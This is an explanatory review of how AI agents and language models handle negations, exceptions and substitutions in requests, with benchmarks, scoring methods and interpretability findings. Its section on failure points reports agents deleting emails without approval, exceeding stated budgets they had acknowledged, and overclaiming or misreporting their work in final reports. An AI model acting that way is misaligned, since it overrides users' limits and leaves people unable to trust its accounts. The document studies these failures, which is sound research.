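# How AI agents handle negations, exceptions and substitutions in user requests

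## What do negations, exceptions and substitutions ask an agent to do?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a request by taking actions, such as calling software tools, clicking through an app or moving a robot. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. People use agents to order food, change computer code, sort email and fetch things from kitchens. When they ask for what they want, they usually also say what to leave out (a negation), when a rule stops applying (an exception) or what to use in place of the usual option (a substitution). These instructions are often only a word or two long, but an agent that gets one wrong can deliver something the user ruled out, even if it does everything else right.

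### From a sentence to an action

Willison, a programmer who writes about large language models (LLMs), gives this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is a piece of software that the model can request by name, such as a function that places a restaurant order. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the process in five steps. The application, meaning the ordinary program around the model, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names one tool and fills in its arguments. The application, not the model, runs the matching code and then sends back the result. The model then either writes a final answer or makes another call.

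An agent ordering a burger might call `place_order(item="burger", remove=["onions"], side="salad")`. It has to put everything the customer wanted into those fields, because the kitchen staff don't read the original sentence and will include onions if the `remove` field is empty.

The instructions that govern a call can come from several people. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents that work in web browsers, ranks an organisation's policies above the user's standing preferences, and those preferences above the instructions for the current task. Under this ranking, an agent keeps a new code repository private if company policy requires it, even when the user asks for a public one.

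### The terms

A negation is wording that rules something out, such as "not", "no", "never" or "without". Its scope is the part of the sentence it applies to. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues distinguish the scope from the cue (the word that introduces the negation) and from the negated event. In their example, "She did not go to the movies, but went to the theater instead", the cue is "not" and the negated event is the going. The scope ends before "but", so the negation does not apply to the trip to the theater, which did happen.

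They also sort negations into two families. Logical operators attach to a word or clause and reverse its meaning. They include "no", "not" and "none", exclusion words such as "except" and "besides", and word parts such as "un-" and "-free". The second family, lexical negation, has no separate operator. "Avoid" and "refuse" are negative in themselves, while "fast" and "slow" negate each other only as a pair. A customer can therefore leave out onions by saying "no onions", "everything except onions", "onion-free" or "skip the onions", and a program that searches for "no" and "not" will catch only the first. Quantifiers add a further distinction, because "not every pizza should have cheese" and "no pizza should have cheese" both deny "cheese on every pizza" but lead to different orders.

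An exclusion clause removes members from a set, as in "any tool except the knife". Petcu and colleagues treat this as set subtraction. If S is the set of candidates and E the set of exceptions, the permitted choices are S \ E, everything in S that is not in E. The user still wants a tool, so doing nothing doesn't satisfy the request. Exclusion clauses are also easy to satisfy by luck. A robot that ignores "except the knife" and picks at random from ten tools will choose a permitted one nine times in ten.

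A conditional exception is a condition under which a rule stops applying, usually introduced by "unless", as in "Water the plants on Friday unless it has rained." The agent has to find out whether it has rained before it knows what to do.

A default is what the agent or the software will choose if the user says nothing, such as the medium fries an app has already ticked. A person's habits can also serve as a default, but they don't settle every detail. *iPrefBench*, a test of phone agents by Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), includes the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". Past reservations show which restaurant, but only the user knows the time and party size. Many negations and substitutions are instructions to depart from a default, so an agent that loses the instruction falls back on what the user wanted to avoid.

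A substitution replaces one option with another, either because the user asked ("oat milk instead of cow's milk") or because the first choice is unavailable. The agent has to remove one option and add the other, and it can do one without the other. In a self-correction, the user changes their mind within a request, as in "with cheese, wait, no cheese", and the later words cancel the earlier ones. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordering program whose training included no such corrections and which produced an order for a pizza with both cheese and no cheese.

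Finally, a user can impose a restraint rule, such as "Don't send anything until I have read it." The agent obeys by not acting, or by stopping and handing the task back.

### One order, worked through

A user whose usual burger comes with onions and fries might tell an ordering agent, "My usual burger, but no onions. Swap the fries for a salad unless the dressing has nuts. If they are out of salad, leave the side off." The correct order depends on the menu that day.

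| State of the menu | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|
| Salad in stock, no nuts in the dressing | Burger without onions, salad, no fries |
| Salad in stock, nuts in the dressing | Burger without onions, fries |
| Salad out of stock, no nuts in the dressing | Burger without onions, no side |
| Salad out of stock, nuts in the dressing | Burger without onions, no side; on another reading, fries |
| Salad in stock, dressing ingredients unknown | Find out or ask before choosing a side |
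| Usual burger unavailable | Ask before ordering anything |

If the dressing contains nuts, "unless" cancels the swap, so the customer gets the default fries. A salad without dressing might be a good idea, and the agent could suggest it, but ordering it without asking would be a substitution the customer never requested.

The fourth state is harder because the last sentence has two possible meanings. Read literally, it removes the side whenever the salad has run out. It could also be a backup for the swap alone, in which case the fries stay, because the nuts had already cancelled the swap. A short question to the customer would settle which one applies. Anyone who turns this request into a test has to accept both outcomes or reword the request.

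An agent can get this order wrong by misreading the scope of "unless the dressing has nuts". If the dressing does have nuts and the agent applies the clause to the whole request, it cancels the meal. If it applies the clause to both changes but not the burger, it correctly restores the fries but also restores the onions. If it ignores the clause, it serves the customer nuts. It can also misread the scope of "no onions". In *Dialogue Meaning Representation for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2022) annotate fast-food conversations and warn of "overkill", in which a system treats the negation of one item as cancelling the order around it. One of their customers, having added butter and onions to a sandwich, says "I want no toppings, instead order me a soda". The agent should remove the toppings but keep the sandwich.

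A second example comes from *PIZZA* (Arkoudas, Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues, 2022), a collection of pizza and drink orders, each paired with a version a computer can execute. "No peppers or onions" means no peppers and no onions, so an agent that applies the "no" only to the peppers will put onions on the pizza. In "peppers and ham but no onions", the "no" applies only to the onions. Some orders leave even a careful human unsure. Arkoudas and colleagues point out that "four pizzas, half with ham and half with peppers" could mean two pizzas of each kind, or four pizzas that each have two different halves.

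### What counts as success

An attempt succeeds only if the agent completes the task and breaks no constraint. Levy and colleagues turn this condition into a score, Completion under Policy. Let C be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not, and let V be the number of violations. The attempt earns

C × 1[V = 0],

where the second factor is 1 when there are no violations and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

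In the first state of the menu, with salad in stock and no nuts, a checker that looks only for a confirmed order with one burger and one side will pass four orders, with or without onions and with salad or fries, but the customer asked for only one of them. Levy and colleagues found that an older generation of web agents completed an average of 24.3% of tasks, and 15.0% without breaking any policy.

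Newer agents also show a gap, though its causes vary. Claude Opus 5, the best agent that Ning and colleagues tested, met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the required operations, but met every criterion on only 47.7% of tasks. Much of that shortfall came from the agent failing to ask about details the user had left out, so it doesn't directly measure how often the agent broke instructions. In *World of Workflows* (2026), a test built on business software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 32% of tasks but only 4% without breaking a constraint. Many violations came from automatic processes that the agent's actions triggered but it couldn't see, so an agent can break a rule even when it understands it.

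Scoring only whether an agent obeys prohibitions would be no better, since an agent asked for a burger without onions could pass by ordering nothing. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, includes 2,640 trials of tasks with at least one prohibition. Agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of these trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. Under a restraint rule, an agent completes the task by stopping at the right moment, and a fair checker has to credit that.

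The condition's drawback is that it treats all violations alike. A slice of onion and a nut dressing both bring the score to zero. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026), a study of restaurant-ordering models, therefore reports a separate rate for unsafe acceptances, such as accepting an order that conflicts with an allergy the customer has mentioned.

### Four points of failure

If a burger ordered without onions arrives with them, we can't tell why from the order alone. The agent may have misunderstood the instruction, lost track of it during the task, or knowingly acted against it. The agent's report to the customer can also be true or false, whether or not the burger has onions.

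Scope errors suggest that the agent misunderstood the request. In Li's example, "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", the order needs a separate line for each bowl, but the model Qwen3-30B-A3B returned two bowls with avocado.

An agent can also understand an instruction and lose it later. Models can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so many systems replace the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent suggest emails for deletion under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the rule. Summaries seem especially likely to drop prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026)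 found that summaries in 44 real sessions lost 36.8% of the users' instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6.2% of their feature requirements.

Forgetting cannot explain every failure, though. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer screens, shows more clearly that an agent can fail to act on a limit it remembers. Users stated a budget, and the agent exceeded it in 61.0% of runs in one setting and 38.5% in another. In more than three fifths of those runs, the agent's final message named the limit. One message confirmed a climbing course at £120 while noting that the available credit was only £105. The agent had evidently read and remembered the limit, though *SEAM* acknowledges that it may have taken the figure for a preference rather than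 a rule. *MetaAct* (2026) calls this kind of failure the "knowing–doing gap", and *TellOnce* (2026) uses "access–compliance gap" for cases where a coding agent has access to a user's earlier correction but violates it anyway.

The last failure happens when the agent reports its work. If it tells the customer that the dressing is free of nuts without having opened the ingredient list, the claim is unsupported even if the dressing turns out to be safe. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final messages with records of which files the agents had opened. Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the skipped files. The problem is less extreme but common in everyday programming work.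 In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports.

Honesty matters most when the agent cannot meet the request in full. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that say so, say so and offer an alternative, silently change the request, or pretend to have met it. If the salad is unavailable, an agent that silently changes the request or pretends to have met it could order the same fries as an agent that asked first.

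### Measuring the errors

The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the instruction required. It needs a baseline, because an agent may do the right thing without any instruction. Wang and colleagues measure compliance with the rule absent, with the rule given before compaction, and with the rule restated at the end. They then compute

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) / (compliance with the rule restated − compliance without the rule).

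Suppose the three rates are 50%, 60% and 90%. Compliance after compaction looks tolerable at 60%, but most of it would have occurred anyway. Effective retention is only (60 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 25%.

A paired test deals with the same problem by comparing two requests that differ only in the negation, exception or substitution. Petcu and colleagues pair search queries with and without a negation, and give credit only if the system ranks the right document first for both. Random guessing scores 25%. A system that ignores the negation ranks the same document first each time, so it gets half of the single queries right but none of the pairs. The burger order can be tested the same way, with and without "no onions". For "unless", the tester also has to vary the menu, because an agent that ignores the exception appears to handle it correctly if the dressing never contains nuts.

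The hardest errors to catch are silent errors, which are wrong results that look valid and so alert neither the software nor the user. Ahmed and colleagues sort every test order into one of four outcomes: correct, silently wrong, unreadable by the software, or refused. The last two are visible, so the system can ask the customer again, but a silently wrong order goes straight to the kitchen. Strict output formats do not help much, since a burger with onions is a valid order even when the customer asked for no onions. In *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders*, Ahmed, Dunaev and Al Awad (2026) show a well-formed ticket that is missing only the customer's coke, and nothing on the ticket indicates the omission. They could detect it only because their test data include the correct order for comparison, which a restaurant does not have.

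## Do language models understand negated sentences?

An agent can only follow "no onions" reliably if the language model inside it understands the phrase. Researchers test that understanding outside of agent tasks by giving a model a negated sentence and asking whether it is true or what follows from it. Large models released in 2025 get most simple cases right. Small ones, with a few billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), still get many wrong. In most of these tests, however, the model must answer immediately, and models tend to do better when they can write out their reasoning first.

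### From 2020 to 2023

Kassner and Schütze (2020) asked early language models, such as Google's BERT, to fill gaps in sentences, and found that the models barely distinguished "Birds can ..." from "Birds cannot ...". BERT filled the gap directly, with no chance to reason first.

Standard benchmarks had mostly missed the problem because they contained so little negation that a model could ignore every "not" and score almost as well. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) found negation words in only 4.34% and 1.89% of the statements that models had to judge in two widely used collections.

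Making models bigger didn't seem to help either. Jang, Ye and Seo reported in 2022 that larger models did worse on negated prompts, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) introduced a set of negated questions on which performance did not rise steadily with size. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested whether the GPT-Neo models, which had no separate reasoning step, could tell if one sentence follows from another. Size had almost no effect, and the largest model often did worse than the smaller ones, even when the prompt stated that the task involved negation. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues built *This is not a Dataset* (2023), a collection of about 400,000 true and false sentences, two thirds of them with a negation. Training on such sentences helped, but the improvement did not carry over well to new kinds of negation.

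The GPT-Neo models had at most six billion parameters and nobody would build an agent on them now, so their results are a poor guide to current models. The results also leave open whether model size really makes no difference.

### Does size help?

Vrabcová and colleagues tested whether language models understand negation using textual entailment, a task in which the model reads a premise and decides whether a second statement follows from it. For example, one premise reports that *Quay* premiered in New York City, and the model has to judge "Quay premiered in LA" and "Quay didn't premiere in LA" separately. Exactly one statement in each pair follows from the premise, so a model that understands negation should do equally well on affirmative and negated statements. The English data contain 2,600 pairs about facts from Wikipedia and 6,261 about captions of everyday photographs. The nine models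 tested, which had 1.5 billion to 123 billion parameters, had to complete "The answer is:" with True or False, so they could not reason first.

Larger models mostly handled negation better. On the English Wikipedia facts, accuracy on negated statements was 28.0% lower than on the others for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, 5.3% lower for the 7-billion-parameter version and 2.4% lower for the 72-billion version. The drops were larger on the captions, at 33.8%, 16.9% and 14.1%, and a tenfold increase in size beyond 7 billion parameters helped very little. Mistral's 22-billion model even did much worse than its 12-billion one on English captions, with a drop of 24.3% compared with 5.2%. Vrabcová and colleagues suspect that the captions depend more on common sense, and that models then rely on familiar patterns instead of the logic of the sentence.

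They also translated the pairs into Czech, German and Ukrainian. The paper's summary describes the differences between languages as not statistically significant, but they were significant in its own test (p = 0.0046). The gap is clearest in Czech, which can express one negation with several negated words. On the captions, the largest models lost 13.6% in Czech and between 10.1% and 10.9% in the other languages.

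These results change the 2023 findings only for the easiest kind of negation, a "not" on the main verb. The pairs contain no double negatives and do not test scope, which caused the error in the previous section's burger order.

### Choosing the exact opposite

*Thunder-NUBench* (So et al., 2025) tests scope more directly. Each of its 1,261 questions gives a sentence and four rewritten versions, and the model has to pick the version that reverses the truth of the whole sentence. For "The man who owns the car is my neighbor," the correct choice is "The man who owns the car is not my neighbor." One wrong choice, which the benchmark calls local negation, puts the "not" elsewhere ("The man who does not own the car is my neighbor"). Another contradicts the original without using a negation, and the last is a paraphrase. Two of the four options contain "not," so a model cannot identify the correct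 one by looking for that word alone.

The models tested by So and colleagues had to answer with only a letter, without reasoning. The researchers tried two instructions, one giving a short definition of the required negation and the other a detailed procedure for constructing it. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Who answered | Short definition | Detailed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 43.8% | 45.9% |
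| Qwen3-8B | 58.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.1% | 93.6% |
| People (average of 11, on 50 questions) | not tested | 78% |

Larger models do better here too, and the best models beat the average person. But the human scores ranged from 58% to 96%, even though all eleven people were native or highly proficient English speakers who presumably know what "not" means. The lower scores seem to come from the benchmark's strict definition of an opposite. The opposite of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is that he failed to do at least one of the two. "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" is incompatible with the original, but it isn't the exact opposite, because both sentences are false if he never submitted the report. GPT-4.1 mini's score also jumped when it received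 the detailed procedure, which suggests that some of its errors came from not knowing the benchmark's rules.

With the detailed procedure, Qwen3-32B chose the local negation in 79% of its errors. The model had evidently detected a negation but picked the wrong part of the sentence. An ordering agent with the same weakness might detect the "no" in "peppers and ham but no onions" and still remove the wrong topping.

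### Failing on the negation or on the fact

A model can also get a negated question wrong because it doesn't know the fact in the first place. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, separate the two by asking each question in both forms. Their example comes with a passage about Jimi Hendrix. Asked who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, Mistral-7B answered "Jimi Hendrix". Asked who did *not* set fire to his guitar there, it gave the same answer. Kim and colleagues call this negation blindness. Let P be the set of questions that the model answers correctly in the positive form, N the set for which it gives that same answer to the negated form, and Q the set of all questions. The score is

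|P ∩ N| / |Q|,

and lower is better.

They tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, at first with prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. The most striking result was Llama's on the multiple-choice version, where it answered 95.2% of the positive questions correctly but only 31.2% of the negated ones. Its blindness score was 67.7%. In the four-option example, three of the options are correct answers to the negated question, so a model choosing at random would be right 75% of the time, far more often than Llama was. Llama seems to have kept giving the answer to the positive question even when the question was negated.

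The score is flawed because it divides by all the questions, including those the model couldn't answer in either form. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5 has a slightly lower, and therefore better, score than Mistral (30.9% against 31.7%), and Kim and colleagues conclude that it is less prone to negation blindness. But GPT-3.5 also answered fewer positive questions correctly (75.8% against 91.0%). If we count only the questions each model answered correctly in the positive form, GPT-3.5 repeated its answer on 41% of them and Mistral on 35%, which reverses the ranking.

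The questions are also rather odd. Almost anyone would be a correct answer to the question of who did not set fire to a guitar at Monterey, so a person who heard it might assume that the "not" was a slip. The yes-or-no version is even stranger, since it asks whether "{not Jimi Hendrix}" set fire to his guitar. Some of the blindness to negation may come from models correcting a question that makes little sense, though that would hardly explain a score as low as Llama's.

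Larger versions of Llama 3.1 did better on all four types of question. In multiple choice, the 405-billion-parameter version had a blindness score of about 31%, less than half the 8-billion version's score. Llama did worse on popular subjects, with a 31-point difference in score between the least and the most popular quarter of answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that a well-known fact is so strongly tied to its answer that the model produces that answer whatever the question.

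Training a model to reason helped more reliably than prompting it to. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average blindness score of all four models (Claude's fell from 40.8% to 29.0%), but GPT-3.5 got worse on yes-or-no questions. Kim and colleagues also compared the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained to reason at length before answering. On free-form questions, accuracy on the negated form rose from 49.7% to 80.6% and blindness fell from 46.9% to 17.4%. Accuracy on the positive form dropped slightly, from 88.8% to 86.0%, so the gain did not come from knowing more facts.

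### An audit and its revision

The most alarming numbers in this literature come from *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026). The first version of this audit of 16 models reported that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under a more complex kind. It concluded that models unable to tell "do X" from "do not X" should not make high-stakes decisions autonomously. The revised paper keeps most of the original numbers, but they no longer support that conclusion.

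Each model received all 14 of the audit's moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model then received a proposal, either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and had to agree or disagree. The proposals were about what someone else should do and were not instructions to the model.

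Elkins and Chun measured how often models endorsed an action. Agreeing that someone should rob a store counted as endorsing the robbery, and so did disagreeing that they should *not* rob it. A consistent model would therefore endorse the action equally often under both wordings. The four open-source models, all with four billion parameters or fewer, endorsed it 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not".

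Before the conversion, these models disagreed with "should" statements 76% of the time and with "should not" statements 77% of the time, so the word "not" made almost no difference to their answers. This suggests a failure to process negation, or perhaps just a habit of disagreeing, but either is very different from recommending robbery.

The answer form made matters worse because it didn't specify what the model was supposed to agree or disagree with, and it required the decision before the reasoning. A model that disapproves of robbery might respond to "He should not rob the store" with "disagree", meaning that it disagrees with robbing the store, and then explain why robbery is wrong. The scoring would count this as endorsing the robbery. Such confusion may help explain one of the odder results, in which US commercial models appeared to endorse the robbery 98% of the time when the statement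 used "should not", up from 40% when it used "should".

For the revised version, two trained annotators read 198 responses in full. The automatic scoring had counted 102 of them as endorsements, but the annotators found that 39 of those were not, including 25 in which the model's reasoning opposed the action. After weighting the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate genuine support across all 16 models at 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". Support therefore fell slightly when "not" was added, whereas the automatic scores for the open-source models had shown it more than tripling.

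The human estimates are rough, but they are enough to rule out the interpretation that made the first version so alarming. The annotators saw mostly negated wordings, and the 34% for "should" is higher than the automatic average of about 28%, even though the paper describes the automatic rates as upper limits.

| Claim in the first version | Status in the revision |
|---|---|
| Open-source models endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time | Same figure, now an upper limit that includes many false endorsements |
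| They reach 100% under complex negation | Same figure, but that wording changes more than the negation |
| Models treat prohibitions as permissions | Not tested |
| Chinese commercial models are the most robust | Not supported, because origin is mixed up with model size and access |
| Financial dilemmas are twice as fragile as medical ones | Exploratory, with only two dilemmas per field |
| Models change their stance when the wording changes | Supported for every model on the tested prompts |

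The evidence supports the last claim well. Elkins and Chun measure instability as the gap between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings, and for all 16 models the gap was larger than random variation would produce. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gaps, at 18 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5's was 71 points, close to those of the small open-source models. Two of the four wordings also mention the daughter's surgery, so not all of this instability is due to negation.

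The annotators also found that the decision contradicted the reasoning in 31.8% of the responses they read from the small open-source models, compared with 4.5% for the US models and 3.0% for the Chinese ones. The automatic scoring could not have detected this. The models gave their decision first, so the reasoning could not correct it. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 had a gap of 20 points and the non-reasoning version had a gap of 47. This fits Kim and colleagues' result for Qwen, although it is only one pair of models.

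### What the tests predict about agents

A bad score on these tests is more useful than a good one. If a model treats a sentence and its negation alike, an agent built on it will obey "no onions" only when it would have left the onions out anyway. This matters most for ordering systems and phones that run small models to save money or time, because small models do worst in nearly all of these tests.

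A good score on these tests is weak evidence that an agent will follow a negated request. The test sentences are short and usually contain a single negation, and the model answers as soon as it has read them. An agent has to keep track of the instruction through a long task and put it in the right field of a tool call. It may also understand an instruction and still not follow it, like the agents in the previous section that named the user's budget and then exceeded it. Models also have trouble leaving things out when they write. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated things they had been told to leave out at rates of 37–71%. Elkins and Chun now explicitly leave to later work the question of whether unstable opinions go along with disobeyed instructions.

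There are also reasons to expect current agents to do better than these scores. Many agents reason before they act, which most of the tests prevented, and the newest models tested date from around the end of 2025. But developers sometimes turn reasoning off to make an agent faster or cheaper, and that agent then has to respond to "no onions" without reasoning first, much as the models in most of these tests did.

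## Why does a model repeat the thing it was told to leave out?

Language models often answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" Studies that look inside the models mostly suggest that the "not" does make the usual answer less likely, but often not by enough. This differs from the popular explanation that mentioning a forbidden thing makes it more prominent, much as telling people not to think of a white bear makes them picture one. The studies' findings conflict on which parts of a model are responsible.

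### How a model chooses a word

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If z_t is the score of token t, then

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u),

where the sum covers every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance, "Madrid" with a score of 5 and "Paris" with a score of 3. "Madrid" then has a probability of 88%. If adding "not" to the question lowers its score to 4, the probability falls to 73%, and the model will still usually say "Madrid". The "not" has had an effect, but it would have to take off more than two points before "Paris" became likelier.

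The scores come from a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). The model represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP. The attention heads move information between tokens. In "The capital of Spain is", for example, a head at "is" can bring in information from "Spain". A head's attention to an earlier token is how strongly it draws on that token. The MLP then processes each token separately. It contains thousands of neurons, which respond to particular patterns and raise or lower the scores of particular words. After the last layer, the numbers for the last token determine the scores for the next word. Because the layers' contributions add up, some parts of a model can raise the score of "Madrid" while others lower it.

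Researchers can test what part of a model does by switching it off (ablation) and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also run the model on two prompts, one with "not" and one without, and copy a part's activity from one run into the other (activation patching). If this changes the answer from "Paris" back to "Madrid", that part helped carry the effect of "not". The logit lens computes word scores from a middle layer's numbers as if the model stopped there. It shows which words score highest at that layer, but not whether the layer affects the final answer.

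### Falling back on a favourite answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks. Each pair has an ordinary question and a version with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" added. Four of the benchmarks use only text, and two ask about pictures ("What is not the color of the clean shirt?"). They asked each model the two questions separately and, when it got the ordinary question right, checked how often it gave the same answer to the negated one.

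| Model | Repeated its answer, all questions | Text questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 71.1% |

Llama and OLMo can't process pictures, so the fairer comparison is the last column, which averages the four text benchmarks. Within the Gemma family, larger models repeated themselves less. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent commercial model, did slightly worse on text than the small, open OLMo.

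When the models did change their answer, the new answer was the right kind of thing, such as another city, between 87.2% and 97.8% of the time.

The questions are as odd as the previous section's question about who did not set fire to a guitar. Yoon and colleagues used an automatic judge to remove about 17% of their questions for bad grammar, ambiguity or the wrong scope, but they told it not to reject questions for being unusual. Hardly anyone would ask "What is by no means the capital of India?", so some repeats may again come from models answering a corrected version of the question. The rates in the table are therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would ignore a request for "no onions".

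On average across the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated, although the strength of this link varied between models. A person who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain is in the best position to rule it out. The models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions. A model that tends to say "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will be right about Spain and wrong about France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could compare, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the one they tended to give to negated questions.

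Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" through four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, in cases where the model answered the negated question well. In the early layers, attention heads carry information from "not" to the words that give the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". In the middle layers, other heads carry it to the last token, where the model forms its answer. At that token, "not" shifts the model's internal values in much the same direction whatever the question is about. When they subtracted this shift, Gemma went back to the answer it gives without "not" in up to 48.6% of cases.

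After that, in the later layers, heads that normally draw on "Spain" attend to it less, so "Madrid" loses support. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Some feed-forward neurons then promote particular cities, which tend to be the same ones even when the original answer is different. The model seems to weaken its usual answer and fall back on a default, without identifying what it has to exclude. That would explain both patterns, because the weakening may not be enough to overturn a confident answer, and the default may be the answer the question rules out.

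The failed cases partly support this account. In one important head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when Gemma succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. The researchers then artificially strengthened the changes in 606 failures. Removing the information that five such heads took from those words changed the answer in about 5% of cases. Doubling the effect of "not" on 256 selected neurons changed it in 41%, and doing both changed it in 42%. More than half of the answers still did not change, so something else must also be involved.

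The link with confidence is also not fully explained. Yoon and colleagues tested whether the heads that retrieve confident answers support them more in failures than in successes, as they should if the model repeats these answers because it retrieves them more strongly. They didn't find this in any of the four models. They still used this diagnosis to design a training method that requires a larger correction when the model is more confident.

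The shared "not" direction may not be general either. Subtracting it at the layer chosen for comparison raised the share of original answers from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B but made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B. Another layer might have worked better for Llama.

### Heads that promote the usual answer

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest that the correction often works but other parts of the model then override it. They gave 648 unfinished statements, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", to six models of about 7 billion parameters each. These were base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. For each statement, they compared the scores the model gave to a word that fits ("dog") and a word that would fit without the "not" ("frog").

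The models preferred the right word for 92–97% of the positive statements but only 45–58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Yet "not" clearly had an effect. Zhou and colleagues call a model sensitive to a pair of statements if

z(dog) − z(frog) with "not" > z(dog) − z(frog) without it.

All six models passed on at least 95% of the pairs. Any shift in the right direction counted as a pass, however small, so the result shows that the models register the "not", but it doesn't show that they understand it.

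The researchers then disabled attention at the last token from a certain layer onward by letting the heads there attend only to that token and the prompt's first token, which carries no content. They tried every starting layer and reported the best one for each model.

| Model | Accuracy on negated statements | With later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
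| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Every model improved, by 8 to 21 percentage points, while accuracy on the positive statements stayed close to normal. A model whose attention heads all helped with negation would have got worse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some heads take a shortcut, responding to "amphibian" by promoting words that often appear near it, such as "frog". The gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same statements they used to measure accuracy. The best model still got almost a third of the negated statements wrong, so the shortcut heads can't be the whole problem.

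A finer test on Llama 3.1 8B, which disabled attention in a few layers at a time, located the shortcut heads more precisely. Disabling attention around layer 14 made the model much worse at negation, disabling it around layer 17 made it better, and disabling it near the end had very little effect. So the shortcut heads are just past the middle of the model, close to the heads that handle "not" correctly. The shortcut heads probably form early in training. In checkpoints of OLMo 2 saved during training, accuracy on negated statements first fell sharply and later recovered to around half.

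Zhou and colleagues also asked what the helpful heads do. A model could start from all animals and make the amphibians less likely, which they call suppression, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that itself favours words like "mammal", which they call construction. Using the logit lens, they found signs of both. The heads' output favoured "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Words related to the negated meaning were among those the heads promoted most in more than 80% of examples, and words related to the original meaning were among those they suppressed most in more than 30%.

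The paper concludes that construction plays the larger role. But it counted even one suitable word among the top ten, in any of nine layers, as evidence, and it used another language model to decide which words were suitable. The evidence that both processes occur is stronger than the evidence about which matters more.

### Semantic pressure

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested an outright ban, which neither of the earlier studies did. Rana gave the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a set of 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. For example, "The capital of France is" came with the instruction "Do not use the word 'Paris' in your answer." The model answered each prompt 16 times, for 40,000 answers in total. The figures here come from the first version of the paper, which Rana has since corrected.

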